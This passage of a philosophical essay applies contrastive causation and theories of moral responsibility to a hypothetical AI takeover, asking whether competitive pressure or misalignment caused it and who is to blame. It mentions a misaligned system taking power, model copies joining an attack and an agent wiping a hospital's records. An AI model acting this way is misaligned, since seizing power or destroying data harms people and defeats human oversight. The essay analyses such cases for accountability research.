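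Unlike the earlier answers, this one can favour one contrast over the other. In the race model, we assumed that both alternatives could have happened. If we drop that assumption, there are four possibilities.

| | Some developer could have held back | No developer could have held back |
|---|---|---|
| **An aligned system was within reach** | both contrasts are serious | only a safe release is serious |
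| **An aligned system was out of reach** | only a cautious deployment is serious | neither is serious |

If nobody yet knew how to build an aligned system, an inquiry would learn little by comparing the takeover with the release of one, and more by asking why the developer did not hold its own system back. The aligned release is the more useful comparison if every developer that held back would have lost its funding and staff to one that did not. If both conditions hold, as in the bottom right cell, the takeover was unavoidable by the time of the release, and an inquiry would have to look for an earlier alternative, such as an agreement between governments before the race began.

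Researchers disagree about which cell the real world is in. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods cannot produce an aligned superintelligence, while Kokotajlo thinks enough time would probably make one possible. If Kokotajlo is right, a developer could have reached an aligned system only by waiting. The serious alternative would then be a cautious deployment followed, perhaps years later, by an aligned release.

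What could have happened also depends on whose choices we imagine changing. Perhaps no single developer could have held back, although a government could have made all of them do so. People working in a race to build AI may find it hard to take a halt seriously, but that would be a poor reason for an outside inquiry to leave it out. Woodward himself accepts that people's interests influence which possibilities they treat as serious.

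Seriousness also comes in degrees. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) discusses a fielder who catches a cricket ball heading towards a window. If a second fielder behind the first would have caught the ball, people are still fairly inclined to say that the first fielder's catch saved the window. They are less inclined to say so if there was a wall in the way, and less still if the window was on the moon. We can easily imagine the second fielder missing, but not the ball reaching the moon. Judgments would vary in the same way if a safety team caught a misaligned system before release. People would give the team some credit for preventing a takeover even if a second team would have found the flaw, but much less if the system had been too weak to take over.

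A factor can be a cause even if its absence was not a serious possibility, just as a disease with no known cure can cause a death. If no one could have built an aligned system, the actual system's misalignment still led it to take power. By Montminy and Russo's definition, the misalignment was a cause, because its absence is always a relevant alteration. The lack of a serious alternative is a reason to investigate something else.

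### What the inquiry is for

A regulator and an engineer investigating the same takeover can change different things. The regulator might limit releases or persuade rivals to wait for one another, so she has reason to compare the takeover with a cautious deployment. The engineer can change how a developer trains its systems, so he has reason to compare it with a safe release. Woodward describes causes as handles for manipulating their effects, and each investigator looks for a cause that he or she can change.

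On this view, a contrast's priority within an inquiry depends on what the investigator can do. If the most dangerous rivals are abroad, the regulator may be unable to reduce competitive pressure, and funding alignment research might do more good. The engineer may find that nobody will use a safer training method while it slows development. Each would then need the contrast that seemed to suit the other's inquiry.

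An inquiry's purpose also affects how many contrasts it needs. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal 2015) compares law with genetics. A court wants to contrast what someone did only with lawful conduct. If a boy drowns while a lifeguard is napping, the court has no interest in comparing the nap with going off to smoke a cigarette.

Geneticists want to include contrasts in their causal claims. A snapdragon is red if it has two copies of a certain form of a gene, pink if it has one and white if it has none. Having one copy rather than two caused a pink flower to be pink rather than red, but did not cause it to be pink rather than white. The race model gives the same kind of result. Weber and De Bal hold that all such claims about the flower are equally interesting and that geneticists have to investigate each one separately. A safety researcher who wants to know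 what every possible change would have done would similarly want to fill in the whole table.

Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, argues that contrastive explanations are fragments of a complete explanation, which would combine the answers to every possible contrast. A complete explanation of the takeover would therefore include both pressure and misalignment. But Gijsbers also argues that nobody can give a complete explanation, so every report has to leave some fragments out.

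### More than one causal relation

Hitchcock thinks that there are several causal relations, suited to different purposes, and that looking for "the" causal relation is a mistake. The argument so far has assumed that there is only one, even if it has four places. Philosophers since Hume have called causation the cement of the universe, as if it either joined two events or did not. Hitchcock's view goes further than saying that a takeover has many causes, which most philosophers already accept.

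Hitchcock's example is the contraceptive pill, which used to carry a notable risk of thrombosis (blood clots). Pregnancy also raises that risk, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so for some women the pill lowered the overall risk while raising it by a separate route. Hitchcock calls the combined result of all the routes the net effect, and the result of a single route a component effect. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know the net effect, while a company trying to make a safer pill needs to know the component effect. The company could not excuse itself by replying that the pill already prevents thrombosis overall.

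Competition between AI developers could also affect the risk of a takeover in more than one way. It may push them to release systems early, but it may also give them a reason to look for flaws in one another's systems and publish what they find. A government deciding whether to merge all the developers into a single project would need to know the net effect. If it were only considering a compulsory testing period, it would want to know how much of the risk came from early releases. Someone who says that high rather than low competition raised the risk has stated a contrast for the cause but has not said which of these effects they mean.

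Hitchcock also describes cases in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. In one, a captain and his assistant are trying to kill someone. The captain yells "Fire!", the assistant fires, and the victim, who has heard the order, ducks and survives. Many of the colleagues Hitchcock asked had no clear opinion on whether the order caused the victim to survive, and the rest were evenly split, although everyone agreed on what would have happened without the order. He argues that a verdict would not improve anyone's understanding or decisions, or show that the captain deserved praise.

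Similarly, an AI developer could recklessly release a system that does limited damage but alarms governments into imposing controls that prevent a takeover. Once people know all this, it seems pointless to ask whether the recklessness "really" prevented the takeover.

Northcott disagrees, arguing in *Causation and contrast classes* that a causal verdict can sometimes be very informative about questions of this kind. In one version of his example, the captain had planned to give the order silently by lifting a finger. The captain's yelling rather than lifting a finger saved the victim, and a trainer of assassins would want to know that. Montminy and Russo object that this version adds new facts to the story and so does not show that context affects the original verdict. But it does show that a question with no clear answer can get one when somebody specifies the alternative. In the AI case,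 the governments might well have been alarmed because the release was reckless rather than quiet and careful.

### Choosing a contrast that suits the speaker

If no contrast has priority in general, anyone accused of causing an outcome may seem able to escape the charge by choosing a convenient contrast. For example, the developer could compare the takeover with a safe release and blame misalignment, while its engineers could compare the takeover with a cautious deployment and blame the race.

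The answer to a contrastive question depends on the facts, whoever chooses the contrast. When a company's engineers ask why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, the answer depends on what would have happened under less competitive pressure. If the company's records show that its founders would have released the system anyway, competitive pressure doesn't explain the difference. The engineers may also be part of the answer, since they might have been able to delay the release themselves.

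People often evade a question by answering a different one. Gijsbers imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and explains that putting his hand in a fire would be even more painful. This may explain why he uses a knife rather than a fire, but it hardly explains why he is hurting himself. A developer asked why its system was unsafe evades the question in the same way if it talks only about its rivals.

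People can also criticize the contrast itself. It may have been unavailable. If the developer says that the takeover would not have happened with an aligned system, but nobody could have built one, then the comparison is a poor guide to what the developer should have done. The same criticism applies to a critic who compares the takeover with a delay that no company could have afforded, though an inquiry should ask for evidence of this and not rely on the company's word. (Which options a particular person had is a further question, and it matters more for blame.)

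"Less competition" is too coarse a contrast if only some versions of it would have led to the better outcome. Vagueness about the effect matters less. In *Causation and contrast classes*, the defence minister's taking office can cause a higher budget even if the range of lower budgets includes some that no other candidate would have set. Likewise, "a cautious deployment" can include some arrangements that less competition would never have produced, as long as every version of less competition would have produced one of the others. An inquiry should therefore define "less competition" more carefully than "a cautious deployment".

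A contrast can also presuppose something false. On Lipton's reading of contrastive questions, a developer that explains why its system took power rather than a rival's assumes that one of the two systems was going to take power. If the rival was years behind and would have stopped to test its system, that assumption is false and the explanation fails, even if everything the developer says about its own decisions is true.

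Sometimes a self-serving contrast has none of these faults. The alternative was available, the speaker has described it precisely, and the contrast's presuppositions are true. In that case the answer is correct, and the remedy is to ask another question. In Gijsbers' version of the Willie Sutton story, the questioner is a priest, who can accept Sutton's answer and say he wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than leading a good life. An inquiry could likewise accept that the developer hurried because of its rivals, and then ask why it had released a system it did not know how to control.

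## From the cause selected to the party blamed

Asking why a developer released a system it did not know how to control is close to asking whether the developer was at fault, but naming a cause does not answer that second question. Competitive pressure is a situation and misalignment is a property of a system, so an inquiry that picks either as the cause has still not found anyone to blame.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of "responsible", which they adapt from Hart. Events and facts can be responsible for an outcome in the causal sense, as lightning is for a fire. In their view, only people and institutions can have moral or legal duties, be legally liable or be morally responsible. Someone is causally responsible if they were *a* cause of the outcome, even if they weren't the most important one. Selecting one cause therefore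 does not clear the people whose decisions also contributed. If an inquiry calls misalignment the cause of a takeover, the decision to release the system is still among the causes, and the people who made that decision may still be to blame.

### Control, cause and knowledge

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, states the usual conditions for responsibility in terms of structural causal models, the kind of model that Miller uses. The agent must have had control over the action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that it could have avoided responsibility by doing something else. The condition about belief is circular as it stands, because it mentions responsibility. Beckers replaces it with a comparison of probabilities. There must be some alternative action that meets one of these descriptions:

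1. The agent thought that the outcome was less likely under the alternative.
2. The agent thought that the outcome was equally likely either way, but that under the alternative its own action was less likely to be a cause of it.

Beckers's causal condition starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect. In the race model, the release is a cause because the release and the misalignment together guarantee a catastrophe, and neither does so alone. Beckers also requires that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route.

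If a developer releases its system and a takeover follows, the developer's responsibility depends on the risks it estimated beforehand. The next table gives invented figures for those risks.

| What the developer believed | Risk if it releases | Risk if it holds back | Responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own system is the main danger** | 10% | 2% | yes |
| **An equally dangerous rival will release anyway** | 10% | 10% | yes |
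| **A less careful rival will release instead** | 10% | 15% | not if these are the only options |
| **There is no danger** | 0% | 0% | no |

A developer that expects an equally dangerous rival to go ahead is still responsible, because it could have avoided being the one that caused the takeover. Beckers compares this with a firing squad of ten. Each member may believe that the victim will die whether or not he himself fires, but it would be unacceptable to conclude that nobody is responsible for the death.

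The chance of being a cause matters only when the agent's options make the outcome equally likely. In another of Beckers's examples, an assassin turns on a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Because of how the detonators are wired, this also lowers, from 60% to 40%, the chance that his choice will count as a cause of the explosion, but he is still clearly responsible for it.

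A developer that fears a less careful rival has a better defence. But the definition requires only that *some* available action would have been better, and there are options besides a full release and holding back. If the developer could have released the system to a few closely watched users, at a risk of 5%, it is responsible. The defence that somebody worse would have done it therefore has to be checked against everything the developer could have done.

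It is hard to accept that a developer that saw no danger is not responsible. Beckers introduces the requirement as the *ability* to foresee the outcome, but the definition uses the probabilities the agent actually assigned. A developer that never tested its system and sincerely thought it harmless would therefore escape responsibility by being careless. An inquiry could avoid this by using the probabilities a careful developer would have assigned given the evidence available at the time.

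Responsibility also comes in degrees. Beckers measures it by how far the action raised the risk above that of the best alternative, in the agent's own estimate, plus a weighted amount for how far it raised the agent's chance of being a cause. Suppose all the risk after a release comes from the developer's own system. The developer that could have cut the risk from 10% to 2% then scores 0.08 + 0.10α, where α is the weight, which Beckers leaves open. The developer with an equally dangerous rival scores 0.10α. A dangerous rival therefore removes nearly all of the developer's responsibility if α is close to zero, but less than half if α is 1.

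Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame. Beckers says that to judge whether someone is to blame, we must also consider whether the outcome was bad, whether it was worse than what it replaced, and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently.

### To blame for doing this rather than that

The alternative action in Beckers's definition is a contrast, although Beckers does not call it one. In *Contrastivism #2 (Free Will)*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that people are free only relative to relevant alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* describes his example of Al, an alcoholic who drinks whisky at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday. Al may have been free to drink whisky rather than wine, and at 8 rather than at 9, but he may not have been free to drink whisky rather than something without alcohol, or to drink on Tuesday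 rather than wait until Wednesday.

Blame can also be contrastive. If the whisky belonged to someone else, the owner could blame Al for drinking it rather than Al's own wine, without blaming him for drinking rather than staying sober. Similarly, a developer with no aligned system to release may be to blame for releasing a misaligned one rather than holding it back, but not for releasing it rather than an aligned one.

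Sinnott-Armstrong also applies contrasts to what an action is free *from*. An action can be free from chains, shoves and addiction without being free from all earlier causes. This helps to explain how we can blame a developer for a release that competitive pressure caused, since pressure can cause a decision without compelling it. When we say that pressure caused the release, we compare high pressure with low pressure, but when we blame the developer, we compare releasing with holding back under the same high pressure.

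Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that there is a correct way to decide which alternatives are relevant, and he recommends suspending judgement about claims that leave them out. On this view, we should suspend judgement about "the developer is to blame" until someone specifies the alternatives. Willaschek's *Non-Relativist Contextualism about Free Will* (2010) offers a way to narrow the choice. He argues that the context for a claim about freedom comes from fairly stable social practices, such as holding people responsible or giving scientific explanations, and not from arbitrary moves in a conversation. An economist may properly treat a release as an effect of the market, but the developer's leaders cannot make their decision unfree by repeating that explanation at a hearing about their conduct.

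In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) sorts psychological theories by the questions they answer. He matches Frank Fincham and Jos Jaspars's theory of responsibility to the question of why someone did what they did rather than what they should have done. This question excludes contrasts that set too low a standard. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a person who ought to burn down a neighbour's house while she is at work rather than while she is inside. That may be true, but a person who could have stayed at home and watched television is to blame for burning it down at all. Similarly, a developer that released a dangerous system with some monitoring rather than none is to blame for releasing it at all if it could have waited.

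### The alternative must have been open

Many philosophers accept the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* points out that alternatives can be so limited that blame is inappropriate, even when some remain. It also cites a requirement that, to be criminally responsible, the accused must have had a "reasonable opportunity to avoid" the conduct.

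A developer that blames an AI takeover on competitive pressure may be admitting more than one that blames misalignment. Contrasting what happened with a cautious deployment selects competitive pressure as the cause. That sounds like an excuse, but if the developer could have deployed its system cautiously by waiting, the contrast also shows that it had a choice. Contrasting what happened with the release of an aligned system selects misalignment, which sounds like the developer's own technical failure. But if nobody could have built an aligned system in time, the developer is not to blame for failing to release one.

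The argument fails if the developer could not have held back on its own, for example because its investors would have replaced its leaders and released the system. High rather than low pressure could still have caused the takeover rather than a cautious deployment, but the developer could not have chosen the cautious deployment.

A developer that had no aligned model on the day of release may still be to blame, because its earlier decisions may explain why it had none. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time is to blame for having set out drunk. If a developer cut its safety research to save a few months, the relevant choice is its decision to make that cut. Blaming the developer for that decision would still require showing that the extra research would probably have produced an aligned model.

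Lacking an option is also different from being forced. *The Relationship between Moral Responsibility and Freedom* discusses Michael, who is forced to break a glass. He is not responsible, but perhaps because he was forced and not simply because he was unfree. A developer without an aligned model lacked the option of releasing one, but that did not force it to release the model it had.

Philosophers also dispute the principle itself. In counterexamples made famous by Harry Frankfurt, someone stands ready to ensure that an action happens but never has to step in. Suppose that a government would have seized the AI system and released it if the developer's leaders had hesitated, but they released it without hesitating, for their own reasons. It seems right to blame them, even though the release was going to happen anyway. Young (2017), in *A Response to Coren's Objections to the Principle of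 Alternate Possibilities*, defends the view that alternatives are sufficient for responsibility but not necessary. Moya, in *Alternatives and Responsibility*, argues that people need alternatives to deserve blame but not praise.

Both sides can blame the leaders in this example. The leaders could have refused to release the system and left the government to do it. Refusing would not have prevented the takeover, but they would not have caused it, which is enough to blame them under Beckers's comparison between equally likely outcomes.

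### What each party could have done

Parties other than the developer's leaders might also have acted differently, and the actions open to each party depend on the contrast.

| Party | To bring about a cautious deployment | To bring about an aligned release |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer's leaders** | hold the system back | pay for more alignment work earlier |
| **Its engineers** | report the danger or refuse to prepare the release | find and fix the flaw |
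| **Its rivals** | agree to wait | share their safety methods |
| **Governments** | make every developer wait | fund or require alignment research |
| **The system** | reveal its aims | none, since others trained it |

The leaders usually have the most control, because they set the release date. Their knowledge depends on what their staff tell them, so they have some defence if the engineers concealed a failed test, but much less if the leaders had made it clear they did not want to hear about one.

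The engineers may know more about the danger than the leaders but be less able to stop the release. Porter and colleagues say that nobody should give an engineer the job of delivering a product on time if this conflicts with the engineer's duty to make it acceptably safe. Leaders who assign such a job are to blame for the conflict. The engineer may still be to blame for keeping quiet, since someone who cannot stop a release can normally still report a danger.

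Competitive pressure can even increase the engineers' responsibility. Suppose that skipping a repair raises the chance of a misaligned system from 20% to 60%, and that any misaligned system the leaders release will take power. Skipping the repair then adds 38 percentage points to the risk of a takeover if the engineers think a release is 95% likely, but only 4 points if they think it is 10% likely. By Beckers's measure, engineers are therefore more responsible for careless work when they know that their leaders will release almost anything.

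In a large company, hundreds of people may each contribute a little to the misalignment, which makes it difficult to trace responsibility to individuals. Porter and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They hold that an institution can be morally responsible too, but that its moral agency ultimately comes from its members. Blaming "the company" is therefore a reasonable start, but it does not identify which members could have changed the result.

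A close rival that had not yet released a system when the takeover happened did not cause it through a release. In an example from Beckers, two assassins shoot at the same victim. The faster one's bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the slower one's bullet misses. The slower assassin is to blame for shooting, but not for the death. Similarly, a rival that was about to release a system just as recklessly would be to blame for its recklessness. It may also share the blame for the takeover if it turned down a workable offer to slow down, because accepting would have reduced the pressure on the developer.

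Governments would mostly face blame for omissions. People often say that a government has a moral responsibility to regulate, meaning that it ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes such obligations from being properly accountable for what one has done. A government could have this obligation and not be to blame for the result, for example if developers had hidden the danger from it. Palmer and Liu argue that responsibility for an omission requires alternatives, just as responsibility for an action does. On that view, a government that knew enough and could have made its own developers wait is to blame for not doing so, but not for failing to stop developers in countries where it had no influence.

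Scholars disagree about whether the AI system itself can be to blame. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents, which they describe as the dominant view among philosophers. They argue that the systems cannot choose to act otherwise, whereas others cite the systems' lack of consciousness or understanding. Beckers requires much less for responsibility, counting any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control. On this account, a system that foresaw a takeover and had other actions available could be responsible for it.

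In the Hugging Face incident, some copies of the same model joined the attack while others declined. Anyone who claims that an agent could not have done otherwise therefore needs an argument, though the difference between copies is not enough to show that any one of them had the kind of choice that blame requires. Blaming a system also need not clear its managers, as critics of the word "rogue" feared it would. In one of Beckers's cases, two assassins shoot a victim at exactly the same moment, and each is responsible for the death. Likewise, a system's responsibility for a takeover would not reduce that of the people who released it.

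### Pressure as an excuse

Competition completely excuses a party only if it leaves that party no reasonable opportunity to act differently. This might be true of a junior engineer who would lose a job and the right to stay in the country, but it is rarely true of a company. A company that would lose customers and investors by holding a system back is still able to hold it back. Even if doing so would bankrupt the company, its leaders could choose that and survive it.

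Leaders may reply that they were only responding to the market. Knobe and Malle, who study how people explain behaviour, distinguish a person's reasons for acting from the factors that explain why the person had those reasons. The leaders' belief that a rival was about to release a system was a reason, and the structure of the market helps explain why they believed this. Because the leaders considered that reason and acted on it, an inquiry can ask whether it was a good one.

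Pressure can mitigate the leaders' blame if holding back was possible but would have meant a heavy loss. How much it mitigates depends on how that loss compares with the danger they knew about or should have known about. If they put the chance that their system would kill everyone at 1%, the expected number of deaths was about 80 million, and the survival of one company hardly mitigates their blame. The company's survival would matter more if the danger was smaller and harder to foresee, as it might have been with the agent that wiped a hospital's records. Pressure also mitigates more if the leaders had only days to decide, or if a rival had deceived them about its progress.

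Some developers would go further and offer a justification rather than an excuse, saying that they were right to release the system because a less careful rival would otherwise have released one first. Hilton discusses a justification of the same form for the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. It compares the bombing with a conventional campaign, which would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison does not answer a critic who thinks that the United States could have demonstrated the bomb over an uninhabited area first. Developers likewise need evidence that the rival was less careful and that no third option, such as a restricted release or a joint pause, was available.

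A company has a weaker excuse if it helped to create the competitive pressure it faced. English criminal law has a similar rule for duress, under which people who voluntarily join a violent gang usually cannot use its threats as a defence. A developer that says it had no time for testing can be blamed for helping to create the hurry if it announced an aggressive release date, broke an agreement to wait, or lobbied against a law that would have slowed all its competitors equally.

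Every company in a race adds to the pressure on the others, so a rule that barred them all from citing that pressure as an excuse would be too strict. The important comparison is between the pressure a company faced and the pressure it would have faced if it had behaved better. If its rivals would have raced just as hard, its conduct explains little of the pressure, and the excuse keeps most of whatever force it had. But if the company helped defeat a law that would have given everyone another year, it should not be able to use the lack of that year as an excuse. Its engineers still could, provided they had no part in defeating the law.

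### Experiments on the wording of the question

Psychologists have tested whether the comparison in a question changes the cause people name. In experiments published in 1989 and described by Hilton, Ann McGill found that people explaining why they had chosen a subject such as chemistry tended to mention something about chemistry, while people explaining why a roommate had chosen it tended to mention something about the roommate. McGill proposed that the first question implied a comparison with other subjects and the second a comparison with other people. When she made the comparison explicit, as in "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", the difference between the two kinds of answer became much smaller. She also tested a similar explanation of why people attribute success to personal qualities and failure to circumstances.

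Knobe and Malle doubt that observers generally cite facts about a person to explain that person's behaviour more than the person does, because earlier research grouped together explanations of very different kinds. If they are right, the pattern McGill set out to explain is less general than psychologists had thought, but her result about wording could still hold. For a takeover, that result suggests that asking "Why did this company in particular release its system?" would lead people to talk about the company's leaders, whereas asking "Why did the company release this system in particular?" would lead them to talk about the system.

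Other experiments described by Hilton changed the comparison cases instead of the question. Participants read that John laughed at a comedian, then learned whether other people laughed at the same comedian, whether John laughed at other comedians, and whether he had laughed at this one before. They tended to attribute the laughter to John if nobody else laughed, and to the comedian if John laughed at no other comedian. Cheng and Novick (1991) group McGill's account with Mackie's, in which the answer depends on the causal field. On this account, an inquiry that heard only about developers who had resisted the same pressure would look for something wrong with the one that gave in.

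The answers a study offers can also affect which causes people select. In two of the studies that Hilton reviews, the list of possible answers included combinations of causes, such as something about John together with something about the comedian, and combinations made up 61% and 48% of the answers. In two studies that did not list every combination, they made up 35% and 37%. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a survey offering only "competition" or "misalignment" as causes of a takeover would underestimate how many people blame both.

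Small changes in wording can also alter what people try to explain. Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford asked people to complete sentences about members of parliament (MPs) going to a party. Participants gave reasons for going after "A few of the MPs went to the party because..." and reasons for staying away after "Few of the MPs went...", although both describe a small minority. A report that "few developers held back" might therefore prompt readers to think about competition, while "a few developers held back" might prompt them to think about what made caution possible.

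McGill and Jill Klein (1993) later ran two experiments on when people use contrasts. When nobody had suggested a cause, participants were more likely to compare the event with cases where it had not happened and look for what was distinctive. When they assessed a specific suspected cause, they might instead apply the but-for test. "What caused the takeover?" and "Did competition cause the takeover?" may therefore lead people to reason differently about the same evidence.

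People also seem to know that comparisons persuade. Jamie Amemiya and co-authors asked people to argue for or against a public health policy. Participants systematically chose comparison cases that suited their side by implying what would have happened with or without the policy. The findings held for American college students and for a politically and economically varied sample of American adults. Someone who wanted to blame misalignment for a takeover could likewise describe a hurried release that did no harm, while someone who wanted to blame the hurry could describe a misaligned system that its developer had safely held back.

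None of these experiments was about AI, and they measured which cause people chose, not how much they blamed anyone. Researchers could test blame directly by giving everyone the same account of a takeover, then asking some of them why the developer had not waited and others why it had not released an aligned model. Participants would then say how much they blamed the leaders, the engineers and the system. Researchers could also tell half of each group that the developer could not have waited. If people respect the constraint that alternatives must be open, those participants should blame the leaders less, even when they still name competition as the cause.
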